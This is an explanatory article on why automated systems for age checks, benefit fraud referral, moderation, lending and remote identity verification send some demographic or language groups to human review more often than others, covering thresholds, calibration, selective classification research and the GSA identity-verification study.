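# Unequal escalation rates: when automated systems send some groups to human review more often than others

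## How automated systems pass cases to people

Many automated systems that check identities, pay benefits, assess loans or moderate online posts decide most cases on their own and pass the rest to a person or a slower manual procedure. This handover is called an escalation, and a group's escalation rate is the share of its cases that are escalated. The rate can differ by age, sex, nationality, ethnicity or disability. Sometimes this reflects real differences between the cases, but sometimes the software works less well for one group, so people who have done nothing wrong wait longer and answer more questions.

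An escalation can start in three ways. The software's confidence may be too low for it to answer (deferral), a score may mark the case as probable fraud or error (risk referral), or the person affected may object to a decision (appeal).

### Deferral: the software is unsure

Suppose a 22-year-old opens an age-restricted website, which asks for a selfie and uses software to estimate the visitor's age. If the estimate is well above 18, the site opens. If the estimate is close to 18 or too uncertain, the site asks for an identity document. The Age Check Certification Scheme's *Age Assurance Technology Trial Part F* (2025), a study for the Australian government, compares this to a shopkeeper asking a young-looking customer for ID. It also describes a longer "waterfall" that starts with clues such as the age of an email address, then checks the face, and ends with a document. The last step is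 often an upload rather than a conversation with a person, but it still counts as an escalation here because the visitor has left the quick route and must produce evidence.

(The comparison with shops has legal limits. In England and Wales, according to *How digital verification services can be used to support alcohol purchases* (2026), a digital age check for alcohol must come from a registered verification service, and age estimation does not qualify.)

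The threshold is the score at which the system stops deciding alone, and moving it to protect one group better delays more people in another. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tested this with "challenge" rules for age checks. A Challenge-25 rule admits anyone whose estimated age is 25 or more and sends everyone else to a further check. In the August 2025 edition, one of the more accurate algorithms, from Regula Forensics, wrongly admitted 2.1% of under-18s and delayed 6.9% of adults at a challenge age of 22. At a challenge age of 31, it admitted 0.1% of under-18s and delayed 25.5% of adults.

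Most of that delay probably doesn't come from mistakes. The NIST calculation gives equal weight to every adult age from 18 to 71. Seven of those 54 ages are below 25, so a perfect estimator would still delay 13% of adults under Challenge-25. The Regula algorithm delayed 12.6%. The operator's choice of threshold creates the queue, and the people in it are mostly between 18 and 24. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* describes smaller errors and narrower demographic gaps among the algorithms in NIST's May 2026 edition, but better software shortens this queue only if operators lower the challenge age.

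Most of the burden falls on the visitor, who has to find a passport, photograph it, and hand over more personal data than a face reveals. The site may also lose visitors who give up.

The same logic applies wherever a model attaches a probability to its answer. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, study classifiers that answer only when their confidence reaches a threshold and abstain otherwise. Coverage is the share of cases in which the classifier answers. Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *Unequal Uncertainty*, measure doubt by entropy. For a yes-or-no question with probability *p* of "yes", the formula is

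H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Entropy is 0 when the model is certain either way and reaches its maximum of 1 at *p* = 0.5. A system that defers cases with entropy above 0.88 therefore defers every case with a probability between about 30% and 70%.

### Risk referral: the score is high

Risk referral sends the cases with the highest risk scores to human review. The model may classify these cases as suspicious with high confidence.

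Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses such a model on requests for advances, early payments to people waiting for their first Universal Credit benefit. According to DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a public record of the software, the model uses claim data to estimate the probability of fraud. If the probability is high, the request goes to an employee, who reviews the available information and approves or declines the request. DWP does not tell the employee the risk rating or that a model made the referral. It also mixes in a control group of other requests so that a referral is not in itself a sign of fraud.

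According to DWP, human review adds a median of one day to the claimant's wait when the employee approves the request. That is short, but applicants by definition need money before their first payment, and a median doesn't show how long the slowest cases take. The figure also excludes genuine claimants whom the employee wrongly declines, though they can apply again or appeal.

DWP used to require all Universal Credit claimants to attend a face-to-face appointment before it would pay an advance, which was slower for nearly everyone. Targeting spares most claimants that visit and concentrates the remaining scrutiny on those who score high. Unlike a universal check, targeting almost always produces unequal escalation rates, so it matters whether it is accurate for every group.

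### Appeal: the person objects

In an appeal, a case goes to a reviewer because someone objects to the decision. For example, moderation software might remove a drawing from a life class as nudity. The software may have classified the drawing with high confidence, in which case a rule that sends uncertain cases to review would have missed it. A reviewer sees the drawing only if the poster sees the notice, finds the appeal form and thinks it worth filling in. The platform pays for the reviewer, but the decision usually stands during the appeal, leaving the poster with a missing post or a locked account.

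An appeal rate depends on both how often the system is wrong about a group and how willing and able the group's members are to complain, so a low rate can mean that the system makes few errors or that members have little faith in the process.

### A thousand invented requests

The statistics in this field are simple, but their names are confusing. Suppose an agency receives 1,000 requests for payment, 800 from group A and 200 from group B. A model scores each request for fraud, and the agency refers every request that scores 30% or more to human reviewers, who always reach the right answer.

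| | Group A | Group B | All |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Requests | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Referred and fraudulent | 32 | 8 | 40 |
| Referred but genuine | 48 | 32 | 80 |
| Paid automatically but fraudulent | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Paid automatically and genuine | 712 | 158 | 870 |

The base rate is the share of cases in which the problem exists. Here it is 5% in both groups (40 of 800 cases in group A and 10 of 200 in group B). The threshold is the 30% score. Coverage, the share of cases that the system decides alone, is 90% for group A and 80% for group B, so the escalation rates are 10% and 20%. Members of group B are twice as likely to face a reviewer even though they are no more likely to commit fraud.

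A false positive is a genuine request that the model marks as fraud, and a false negative is a fraud that it lets through. The false positive rate is the share of genuine requests marked as fraud, which is 6.3% in group A (48 of 760) and 16.8% in group B (32 of 190). Each of these 80 false positives is a false escalation. The hit rate is the share of referrals that turn out to contain a real problem, 40% for group A and 20% for group B. Group B has the same base rate as group A but a higher escalation rate and a lower hit rate, which together suggest that the model flags group B's requests too readily.

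A model is calibrated if, among the cases to which it gives a probability of 70%, 70% turn out to be positive. Suppose the model gave all 120 referred requests a one-in-three probability of fraud. Forty were fraudulent, so the score was right for the population as a whole, but the actual fraud rate was 40% in group A and 20% in group B. Sargeant and colleagues build their analysis on this situation, in which a model is calibrated for the population but not for the groups within it. They note that developers rarely check even whether a model is calibrated for the population.

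The meaning of "positive" varies between studies. Hanaoka and colleagues treat "old enough" as the positive answer, so an adult sent for a further check counts as a false *negative*. In *Fairness Theatre* (2026), an evaluation of software that warns universities about struggling students, a false negative is likewise a successful student whom the model labels "at risk". The term "false escalation" avoids this confusion because it always means that the person was genuine, eligible or within the rules.

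The operator of a real system cannot fill in the whole table, because reviewers see the 120 referrals but not the ten frauds among the 880 automatic payments. A random sample is the obvious way to estimate those missed frauds, and DWP's control group can serve that purpose. DWP reports that its model is around three times as effective at finding fraud risk as random selection. If this means that the model's hit rate is three times as high, the gain is real, but most referrals could still be wrong. With a base rate of 5%, the model's hit rate would be 15%, and 85 of every 100 people referred would have genuine claims.

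DWP also compares groups using two of the measures in the table. In its fairness assessment of the software, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), DWP calls differences in the escalation rate "risking disparity" and differences in the hit rate "outcome disparity". It treats a mismatch between them, such as more referrals but fewer confirmed frauds, as a reason to investigate.

### Review as help and review as scrutiny

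Whether a high escalation rate harms a group depends on what the reviewer does. *Aequitas* (2018), a toolkit for auditing models for bias, distinguishes punitive interventions from assistive ones. A punitive intervention hurts the people it reaches by mistake, so an auditor should compare false positives across groups. Unneeded help does little harm, so when the intervention is assistive, the auditor should look for the people the model missed. *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy* (2020) makes the same distinction, with denying bail as a punitive intervention and allocating benefits as an assistive one.

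In the invented table, whether an auditor finds a disparity depends on what escalation is for. If the model looked for students who need tutoring instead of claimants who commit fraud, the same numbers would mean that members of group B were offered a tutor twice as often as members of group A. The model would miss 8 of the 40 students in need in group A and 2 of the 10 in group B, which is 20% in each group, so an auditor who checked for missed students would find no disparity. If the figures are fraud referrals, an auditor would find that genuine claimants in group B face a reviewer more than two and a half times as often as those in group A.

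*Predictive Fairness to Reduce Misdemeanor Recidivism Through Social Service Interventions* (2020) describes a real assistive programme, in which a model identifies people likely to face another misdemeanor charge so that a team can offer them social services. An unnecessary offer wastes some of the team's effort. The people with a grievance are those who would have benefited but whom the model passed over. There are many of them, because the team can prepare recommendations for only a small fraction of the people who will be charged again.

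Many reviews both help and burden the people reviewed. A university's warning flag can bring a student an adviser, but *Fairness Theatre* points out that it can also stigmatise, and that a needless flag uses up an appointment another student needed. A student whom the model wrongly predicts will succeed never comes to an adviser's attention. In lending, a manual review may help an applicant whose credit history is too thin for the model. Sargeant and colleagues, working through a hypothetical credit model, stress that the applicant also waits longer than people whom the model finds easy to score, and that the result depends more on which loan officer handles the file. They object to a two-track process in which group membership helps decide the track, not to human review itself, which the law generally treats as a safeguard. A later section covers the dispute over which comparison should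 count as fair.

### What an escalation costs

Where review is a burden, a rate is only half of the account. *READY or Not* (2026), a paper on deploying AI agents in companies, makes the point about deferral in general: the rate alone gives no information about what happens to the cases afterwards. A simple product supplies the missing half:

expected burden = escalation rate × average cost of one escalation

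The burden of a review can be measured in days, money, hours spent finding documents, or any other unit that suits the case. If a review takes one day for everybody in the invented example, group A's expected burden is 0.1 days per request and group B's is 0.2. If group B's reviews instead take three days because its members more often hold foreign documents, its expected burden rises to 0.6 days, six times group A's, with no change in escalation rates. Even if an agency equalised those rates, group B's burden would still be three times group A's.

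For people who have done nothing wrong, the false positive rate should replace the escalation rate in the product. If reviews take one day for both groups, the gap in the example is then about 2.7 to one, compared with two to one in the headline rates.

Multiplying the share of a group sent to review by the length of the delay gives only an average. The average extra wait in group B is 0.6 days, but 80 per cent of the group wait no extra time and 20 per cent wait three days. For someone without rent money, a three-day wait can be much harder than a wait of 0.6 days. Some burdens, such as feeling under suspicion, cannot be measured in the same unit as the others. A larger problem is that the formula counts only the burden of being reviewed, so it leaves out people whom the system gets wrong and no reviewer sees.

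### Too much review, and none

Unequal escalation therefore covers both too much review for people who did nothing wrong, like the 32 genuine claimants in group B, and no review for people whose cases the system gets wrong with confidence.

The way deferral works explains the second failure. Deferral sends the model's least confident answers to a person, whether they are right or wrong. Confident wrong answers remain automatic unless the operator sets the confidence threshold so high that almost everything goes to a person. Jones and colleagues examined five sets of images and texts and found that the groups with the lowest accuracy had disproportionately many confident wrong answers. Their classifiers date from 2020 and earlier, so the size of the effect may not carry over to current systems, but the mechanism does not depend on the age of the model.

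Doctors often treat fluid around the lung with a chest tube, so a model trained on past chest X-rays can learn to rely on the tube as a sign of fluid. It then does badly on patients who have fluid but no tube, who may be the ones not yet diagnosed or treated. If the model confidently clears such a patient, it does not defer the image to a radiologist. The patient is also unlikely to appeal, having no reason to think anything was missed.

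## Why one threshold sends some groups to review more often

Applying one threshold to every case can make the claimant wait for no good reason or keep the patient's X-ray from reaching a radiologist. A model learns from past cases and scores each new one, and a fixed cut-off then determines who gets an automatic answer and who goes to human review. Some groups can go to review more often than others even if nobody mentions a group at any step.

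### From training data to a threshold

Training adjusts a model to minimize its average loss, a penalty for wrong answers. A group that makes up 1% of the training cases has about 1% of the weight in that average, so the model can do badly on the group while barely raising the average. For a new case, the model produces a raw number for each possible answer, called a logit, and a standard formula turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. Operators usually treat the highest probability as the model's confidence.

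The operator then picks a threshold that meets a target on past cases, such as 80% coverage or at most 5% errors among the automatic answers, and this target is also an average over everyone.

For a yes-or-no question, Jones and colleagues define confidence as

c = ½ log( p / (1 − p) )

where *p* is the probability that the model gives to its own answer. Confidence is 0 at *p* = 0.5, and a threshold τ of 1 corresponds to a probability of 88%. With two possible answers, the entropy rule in the previous section works the same way, because entropy also depends only on how far *p* is from one half.

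Neither rule depends on how good the reviewer is, but the older Chow's rule does. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (Soen, Thobaben and colleagues, 2026) states that under this rule the system should defer when the model's expected loss exceeds the expert's by at least the cost of asking. Suppose the model has a 20% chance of being wrong, the reviewer has an 8% chance, and a review costs a tenth as much as an error. The 12-point difference exceeds the 10-point cost of a review, so the case goes to the reviewer. This is the best possible rule if the probabilities are right. But if the model's estimated chance of error for one group is 5% when the true figure is 20%, that group's cases stay automatic.

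### A gap that shrinks while the ratio grows

Suppose an identity check compares a selfie with a passport photo and produces a match score. Genuine users' scores follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with a standard deviation of 10 in both groups, but the mean is 80 in group A and 75 in group B. The system sends every user who scores below 65 to human review. That threshold is 1.5 standard deviations below group A's mean but only 1 below group B's, so the system sends 6.7% of genuine users in group A to review and 15.9% in group B.

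| Threshold | Group A escalated | Group B escalated | Gap in points | Ratio |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 70 | 15.9% | 30.9% | 15.0 | 1.9 |
| 65 | 6.7% | 15.9% | 9.2 | 2.4 |
| 60 | 2.3% | 6.7% | 4.4 | 2.9 |
| 55 | 0.6% | 2.3% | 1.7 | 3.7 |

Lowering the threshold from 65 to 60 halves the gap between the two groups' escalation rates but raises the ratio of group B's rate to the other group's, even though the model hasn't changed. The operator could truthfully report a smaller disparity by citing the gap, and a critic could truthfully report a larger one by citing the ratio. The ratio rises as escalations become rarer because the tail of a bell curve thins out faster the further it is from the mean.

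The lower threshold spares 92 of every 1,000 genuine users in group B a manual check, but it looks worse when a report gives only the ratio. If a report gives only the gap in points, any system that rarely escalates anyone looks good. Publishing each group's rate at the threshold in use, along with the number of people, is better because readers can then work out either figure. A comparison between two years or two vendors also needs the same threshold or the same overall escalation rate. The report should also include the share of impostors accepted, since a lower threshold lets more of them through.

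Some measures don't depend on the threshold. In this example, a random genuine user from group A outscores a random genuine user from group B 64% of the time. Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026), in *The Margin Knows the Background*, prove that groups have equal coverage at every threshold only if the score is statistically independent of group membership. They also show that a group's shortfall in coverage, averaged over all levels of overall coverage, is

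(1 − π)(½ − q)

where π is the group's share of all cases and *q* is the chance that a random member outscores a random non-member. If group B makes up 20% of genuine users, *q* is 0.36 and the average shortfall is about 11 percentage points. An operator who moves the threshold chooses where on this curve to sit, but the curve stays where it is.

### Why one group's scores are lower

Escalation rates alone don't show the cause of such a difference. For example, a group C could have the same mean as group A but a standard deviation of 15 because its members have worse cameras. At a threshold of 65, the system would escalate 15.9% of group C, the same share as in group B. The two groups' rates differ only at other thresholds. At 60, for instance, the system would escalate 9.1% of group C and 6.7% of group B.

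Sparse training data is the most familiar cause. Suppose a lender has records of 1,000 borrowers from one group, of whom 800 repaid, and 10 from another, of whom 8 repaid. The estimated repayment rate is 80% in both, but its standard error is 1.3 percentage points in the large group and 12.6 in the small one. Sargeant and colleagues distinguish this *epistemic* uncertainty, which comes from limits in the model's knowledge, from *aleatoric* uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the outcome itself. A confidence measure that captures epistemic uncertainty will escalate the small group more often, and *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) criticises confidence-based abstention for its disparate impact on small subgroups. A plain probability has the opposite weakness, since it is 80% for both groups and gives no hint of how few records lie behind the second figure. (Rare kinds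 of case have a similar problem: with 10% of chest X-rays deferred, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of the Same*, found that three deferral methods passed on 38% to 48% of the rarer class.)

Noisier inputs also send some groups to review more often. A blurred selfie or a patchy credit history contains less information about the person, and training the model on more people doesn't supply what is missing. Sargeant and colleagues trace some noisy and incomplete credit histories to historical discrimination and under-representation in lending data.

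A score is miscalibrated for a group when the model's reported confidence doesn't match its accuracy on that group's cases. If a model reports 85% confidence on answers that are right 95% of the time, a 90% threshold sends all of them to human review even though their accuracy is above the threshold. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found that current language models are overconfident on average, more so on hard tasks, but underconfident on the easiest ones. If that pattern holds within a deployed system, a group whose cases are harder for the model will get less review than its error rate warrants.

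Proxies can distort both a model's answer and its confidence. Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, gave six language models three students' exam answers and asked them to match the answers to writers aged 17, 28 and 45. The teenager had written the most formal answer. Three of the models did no better than chance while reporting average confidence of 73% to 88%, and one of them assigned the teenager's answer to an adult in 90% of trials. The models had apparently used formal prose as a proxy for age. In five of the six models, stated confidence was either unrelated to correctness or higher on wrong answers, so escalating the least confident matches would have caught errors no better than choosing matches at random. The study shows that this can happen, but three texts from one exam are too few to estimate how often.

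Finally, some groups' cases may be harder. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) examines software that predicts how students will do on their next question. When 20% of cases were deferred overall, the rate was between 19% and 22% for every gender category, so unequal deferral is not inevitable. But the rate was higher for older students, at 22–29% in school Years 9 to 11 compared with 15–18% in Years 5 to 8. The paper does not treat this as unfair, because no group faced more deferral than the difficulty of its questions would explain. *Tilted Mondrian* (2026) uses information theory to explain when a model cannot avoid leaving several answers open. However, difficulty depends on the information available, so a case that is ambiguous to a model with a blurred photo may be easy for a person who has the passport.

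Separating these causes is useful because they call for different repairs. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) splits a system's shortfall from the ideal into irreducible noise, the model's limited capacity, poor ranking of cases, small samples and changes after deployment. An operator who did this for each group would know whether to spend money on data or on a better model. The paper also warns that the cause may not be statistical, since an institution could use uncertainty estimates as an excuse to defer people it would rather not serve.

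### More abstention, wider gaps

The founding result comes from the 2020 experiments by Jones and colleagues. They chose five datasets in which models were known to rely on shortcuts, which are features that usually accompany the right answer without causing it.

| Dataset | Examples | Question | Shortcut | Worst group's accuracy as coverage fell |
|---|---:|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 202,599 photos | Is the person blond? | Gender | Fell |
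| Waterbirds | 11,788 photos | Waterbird or landbird? | Background | Mixed |
| CheXpert-device | 156,848 X-rays | Fluid around the lung? | Support device | Mixed |
| CivilComments | 448,000 comments | Is the comment toxic? | Mention of Christianity | Mixed |
| MultiNLI | 412,349 sentence pairs | Does one sentence follow from the other? | Negation words | Rose slowly |

Each group was defined by the correct answer and whether the shortcut was present. For example, only 1,387 of CelebA's 162,770 training photos showed blond men. Jones and colleagues trained ordinary models for average accuracy and then raised the threshold step by step.

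Abstention raised average accuracy on all five datasets, as intended, but the "worst group", defined as the group with the lowest accuracy before any abstention, gained much less. On MultiNLI, reducing average coverage from 100% to 50% raised accuracy from 65% to 75% for the worst group and from 77% to 95% for the next worst, so the gap between them grew from 12 to 20 percentage points. On CelebA, abstention lowered the worst group's accuracy because the model was more likely to be wrong about members of that group when it was more confident.

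To explain this, they looked at the *margin*, which is the model's confidence with a plus sign if the answer is right and a minus sign if it is wrong. The system escalates every case with a margin between −τ and τ. Margins of τ or more are correct automatic answers, and margins of −τ or less are automatic errors. The accuracy of the automatic answers is therefore

P(margin ≥ τ) / [ P(margin ≥ τ) + P(margin ≤ −τ) ]

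Suppose margins are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the mean is 1 in a well-served group and −0.25 in a badly served one. With no threshold, the model is right on 84% of cases in the first group and 40% in the second. With a threshold of τ = 1, its automatic answers are right 96% of the time in the first group and 32% in the second. The system escalates the badly served group more often, at 67% of cases against 48%, but 38% of that group's errors still go unreviewed, compared with 14% of the other group's.

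Jones and colleagues prove that this pattern holds for any group whose margin distribution is symmetric and meets a condition on its shape that the normal curve satisfies. For such a group, raising the threshold steadily improves accuracy if the model starts out right at least half the time, and steadily worsens it otherwise. The theorem doesn't cover every case in the experiments. On Waterbirds and CheXpert-device, the worst group's margins were skewed, and its accuracy first rose and then fell.

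A group that starts with lower accuracy might fall further behind under any method of abstention, so Jones and colleagues compared real systems with a *group-agnostic reference*. The reference keeps the same total numbers of right and wrong automatic answers as the real system but chooses them at random, regardless of group. If the real system keeps 60% of all right answers and 20% of all wrong ones, the reference keeps those shares in every group. A group with 65 right answers and 35 wrong ones would keep 39 and 7, for an accuracy of 85%. The real classifiers did substantially worse than this reference on their worst groups, and a different confidence measure gave similar results.

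Mathematically, the reference appears hard to beat. Raising the threshold from zero removes borderline cases first, so a group benefits only if its errors are near the border. If the model is wrong on 25% of the worst group and 5% of everyone else, the worst group needs at least five times everyone else's density of borderline cases to match the reference at the start. Groups with many confident errors rarely meet that condition.

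These experiments show how abstention can fail, but not how often it fails groups such as women or migrants. The datasets were chosen because they contain shortcuts, and the groups depend on the correct answer, so nobody could sort new cases into them without already knowing that answer. The effect also largely disappeared when training had made accuracy more equal across the groups, a remedy discussed in a later section.

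### A low escalation rate can hide the worst errors

A system may therefore escalate too few cases from the group it misjudges most. In an invented example with two groups of 100 cases each, the system escalates 20 cases from the first group and gets 2 of the other 80 wrong. It escalates only 10 from the second group and gets 25 of the other 90 wrong. An auditor who compared only escalation rates would conclude that the system treats the first group worse, although it wrongly decides more than ten times as many automatic cases in the second.

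Lowering the first group's escalation rate to match the second's would make the two groups look equal, but the 25 errors would remain. Like the missed frauds in the previous section, these errors can be found only by checking a sample of the automatic decisions, and here the sample has to include decisions from each group.

### What newer models have changed

Jones and colleagues trained a separate model for each task, but many operators now use a general model without retraining it. The effect also appeared when Sahoo and colleagues tested three such image-and-text models on Waterbirds. At about 80% coverage, with the difference between the top two logits as the confidence score, the least-covered group had coverage 13 to 22 percentage points below the average. The worst group's error rate exceeded the group-agnostic reference in five of six combinations of model and prompt wording. With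 OpenAI's CLIP model, for instance, it was 28.1%, compared with a reference of 22.7%.

The result did not carry over to a second dataset, NICO++, which has 60 object categories in six kinds of setting, and where the worst group was not clearly above the reference. When Sahoo and colleagues used the highest logit alone as the score, the Waterbirds gaps shrank to between 4 and 6 points, but overall error rose by 1.5 to 2.3 points. On NICO++, the same change raised error in the worst setting by 5.4 to 6.6 points. The groups in both datasets are backgrounds and settings, so the study supports the mechanism but does not measure its effect on people.

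A single threshold can send speakers of some languages to review more often than others. In *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage*, Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) sent the same 1,000 voice-assistant requests in 51 languages to commercial services from OpenAI, Microsoft and Perplexity that return a probability for every option on a list. With the threshold at 90%, OpenAI's model automatically handled 59% of English requests, 36% of Swahili ones and 27% of Javanese ones. For example, it correctly understood a request for the time in all three languages, but its confidence was 98% in English, 52% in Swahili and 30% in Javanese, so only the English speaker would have got an automatic answer.

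Lower accuracy explains only part of this. Among requests that a service interpreted correctly in both languages, the English version cleared the threshold more often, by an average of 8.6 to 11.7 percentage points depending on the service. The direction of translation doesn't explain the gap, because the English version also cleared the threshold more often, by 25 to 33 points, when native speakers of 16 African languages wrote the requests and the English version was the translation.

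The main problem here was unnecessary review. No more than 8.2% of the automatic answers were wrong in any language, but 32% of Swahili requests went to a person even though OpenAI's model had the right answer, compared with 22% of English requests. A standard calibration test detected no difference between English and any other language for that model. Calibration measures how well confidence matches accuracy, so a model can pass the test in two languages while giving far fewer high-confidence answers in one of them.

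The failure reversed on a different task. When Yao and colleagues asked the same OpenAI model whether one sentence followed from another, the error rate among its automatic answers reached 29% in Urdu. In *XDecideBench*, Šuppa and Kopčan (2026) used the same kind of task and found that a threshold set on English data to allow 5% errors let through 7.8% to 12.4% in German and French, both widely used languages. An operator can therefore learn little from a check on voice commands about whether the same threshold is safe for another task.

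Grimbly (2026), in *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence*, tested how well models' confidence separates right answers from wrong ones on exam questions in English and 16 African languages. Across seven open models, a randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one 82% of the time in English and 60% of the time in the African languages; chance would give 50%. To keep their error rate at the English level, the models could answer only 7.6% of the African-language questions. If confidence had ranked every right answer above every wrong one, they could have answered 51%, so low accuracy and poor ranking each account for about half of the shortfall.

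Grimbly then recalibrated the confidence scores for each language. Calibration error fell from 0.43 to about 0.05, but coverage at the English error rate did not improve. This kind of recalibration changes the scores but not the order in which they rank the answers, so the confident errors stay at the top. It can help when the same score corresponds to different accuracy in different groups, but not when a model's scores fail to separate its right answers from its wrong ones.

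The study also shows how hard it is to tell whether the gap comes from unreliable confidence or from harder questions. When Grimbly kept only the hardest English questions, so that accuracy matched, the gap nearly vanished, because the models' confidence was also unreliable on those questions. When the comparison used questions of equal difficulty in English, between 54% and 91% of the gap remained. Even then, the models usually made more mistakes in the African languages, so either explanation could account for the rest. The models had at most 32 billion parameters, and the figures may be better for the strongest current systems. However, the commercial services that Yao and colleagues tested in 2026 still showed a gap between languages.

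### Guarantees that hold only on average

Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a set of answers, large enough to contain the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. An operator can automate the cases where the set has one member and escalate the rest. The guarantee is attractive because it needs no assumptions about how the model works, but it holds only on average across all cases. If group A makes up 80% of cases and group B makes up 20%, the system meets a 90% target even when its sets contain the right answer 92.5% of the time for group A and 80% of the time for group B.

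Operators can set a separate threshold for each group so that both reach 90% reliability. The sets for the group on which the model performs less well then tend to get larger, and fewer of them have a single member, so more of that group's cases are escalated. Yao and colleagues found that separate conformal sets for each language widened English's lead in single-answer sets on OpenAI's service. *Beyond Procedure* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much prediction sets improved decisions in different groups. The benefits were more equal when the sets were of similar size, while equalising reliability often made them less equal. Most of this work used language models in place of human decision-makers, but Liu and colleagues report that earlier randomised trials with people found effects in the same direction.

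A related technique limits the error rate among automatic answers. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, set a limit of 10% and found that a single threshold broke it in up to 47% of trials when the mix of groups changed after calibration. Thresholds for separate groups kept two of their three models within the limit on a science exam, but coverage fell by 22 to 37 points. (The groups were subjects and levels of difficulty.)

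A small group may also have too few past answers to set its own threshold. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is at most 10%, an operator needs at least 29 past automatic answers with no mistakes. With 20 flawless answers, the upper limit on the error rate is still 13.9%, so the system must escalate everyone in the group, however good the model is. The operator could instead use a larger group's threshold, but it may not fit the smaller group.

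## Identity checks that genuine users fail

People increasingly have to prove who they are with a phone camera to open a bank account, claim a benefit or apply for a loan online. They submit a photo of an identity document and a selfie, and software checks whether both show the same person. Genuine users fail these checks fairly often, and in some products certain groups fail more often than others. Researchers know much less about what happens to genuine users after they fail.

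### From the document photo to the fallback

An identity check usually starts with photos of a document, such as the front and back of a driving licence. The software must find the document in the picture, read it, and determine whether it is authentic and in date. A genuine user can fail at this stage because of glare, a worn card or a recently expired licence, and someone without photo ID can't start.

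The user next takes a selfie. A dark room, an old phone or an unsteady hand can make the image unusable. A liveness test then checks for signs that the camera is pointing at a living person rather than a printout or a screen. Some tests ask the user to turn their head, and a user who can't follow the prompt may fail. Finally, the software compares the selfie with the document photo. If that photo is ten years old, a genuine user can score below the threshold.

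Small failure rates at each step add up. If genuine users had a 97% chance of passing each of these four steps, and the steps were independent, 11.5% would fail at least one. If the chance were 95%, 18.5% would fail. A two-point gap between groups at each step would therefore become a gap of about seven points overall, and testing only the face matcher would miss most of it.

A user who fails may get another attempt, but someone with an expired licence will fail again, and so will many people with a poor camera. A second attempt therefore helps fewer people than it would if attempts were independent. In that case, a product that rejects 10% of genuine users in one group and 20% in another would reject only 1% and 4% after two attempts. Users who still fail are left with a slower route, such as a video call with an agent, which requires a decent connection; a letter containing a code, which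 requires a stable address; or a visit to an office, which requires transport and free time.

### Five products and 3,991 people

The most useful evidence on the whole identity check comes from the US General Services Administration (GSA), which provides shared services to federal agencies. In *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification*, Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues (2024) tested complete products on people using their own phones in their own surroundings, whereas most earlier research ran stored photos through a face-matching algorithm.

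GSA recruited the participants between August 2023 and April 2024. According to its *Equity Study reaches 4000 participants*, GSA wanted equal representation of Asian American and Pacific Islander, American Indian, Black, Hispanic and white people. Participants chose their own skin tone from the Monk scale, a chart of ten shades. 3,991 people tried five commercial products in random order, photographing their document and face for each one. The study uses animal names for the vendors to keep them anonymous.

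| Product | Genuine users rejected | Error bounds | Groups outside the bounds |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Marmot | 10.5% | 6.0–15.0% | None |
| Badger | 14.3% | 6.4–22.2% | None |
| Wombat | 14.6% | 9.7–19.5% | Asian American and Pacific Islander (below) |
| Dingo | 15.8% | 10.3–21.3% | Black; four darkest skin shades combined (above) |
| Hedgehog | 53.1% | 44.9–61.3% | None |

Even the best product rejected one genuine user in ten. Dingo rejected Black participants, and participants with the darkest skin, more than 21.3% of the time, at least a third above its average. Wombat performed better for Asian American and Pacific Islander participants than its bounds allowed. Fatima and colleagues count two products as equitable and treat Hedgehog separately because it performed badly for everyone. An agency that bought Hedgehog instead of Marmot would wrongly reject five times as many people, so the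 choice of product can matter more than the differences between groups within a single product.

The bounds come from a bootstrap, a way of estimating how much the results would have varied if GSA had happened to recruit different people. For each product, a computer drew a new sample of the same size from the participants, allowing the same person to come up more than once, and recalculated the false rejection rate in every group. It recorded the largest change in any group's rate, up or down. After 1,000 draws, Fatima and colleagues set the product's margin, M, at the value that only 2.5% of those largest changes exceeded. They call a product inequitable for a group whose rate falls outside

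overall rate ± M

Using the largest change guards against false alarms. The study compares 13 groups: five by race or ethnicity, two by gender, three by age and three by skin tone. If each group had its own independent test at the 5% level, about half of perfectly fair products would fail at least one.

The drawback is a wide margin. Badger could have rejected 6.5% of one group and 22% of another, more than three times as many, and still passed. A pass in the table is therefore weak evidence that a product treats groups equally. Fatima and colleagues also note that the rejection rate for the 576 darkest-skinned participants came close to the upper bound in Hedgehog, Wombat and Badger. One product above the bound and three just below it look like a common pattern, but the four results are not independent because largely the same people tested every product.

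The published rates don't show why Dingo's disparity arose, because they combine rejections caused by the document, the camera, the liveness test and the face match. GSA planned to analyse which step caused the most false rejections and whether people with newer or more expensive phones did better. If phones explain much of the gap, a better face matcher won't close it. The results also omit how often each product accepted impostors, so Marmot's low rejection rate could partly reflect a more lenient threshold.

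The larger omission is that the study doesn't cover what people do after a rejection. Participants never learned whether they had passed, so nobody retried, called an agent or gave up on a benefit because they had failed. The analysis also excludes people who abandoned the study midway. Fatima and colleagues suspect that these people were less comfortable with the technology, in which case the true rejection rates are higher than the study reports.

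### Waiting for a video agent

During the pandemic, at least 25 US state agencies hired a company called ID.me to verify people claiming unemployment benefits. Two committees of the House of Representatives later investigated, and their findings appear in the House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis' *Chairs Clyburn, Maloney Release Evidence Facial Recognition Company ID.me Downplayed Excessive Wait* (2022). ID.me told the committees that 10% to 15% of users could not get through its automated check and had to show their documents to an employee on a video call. That escalation rate presumably includes some impostors.

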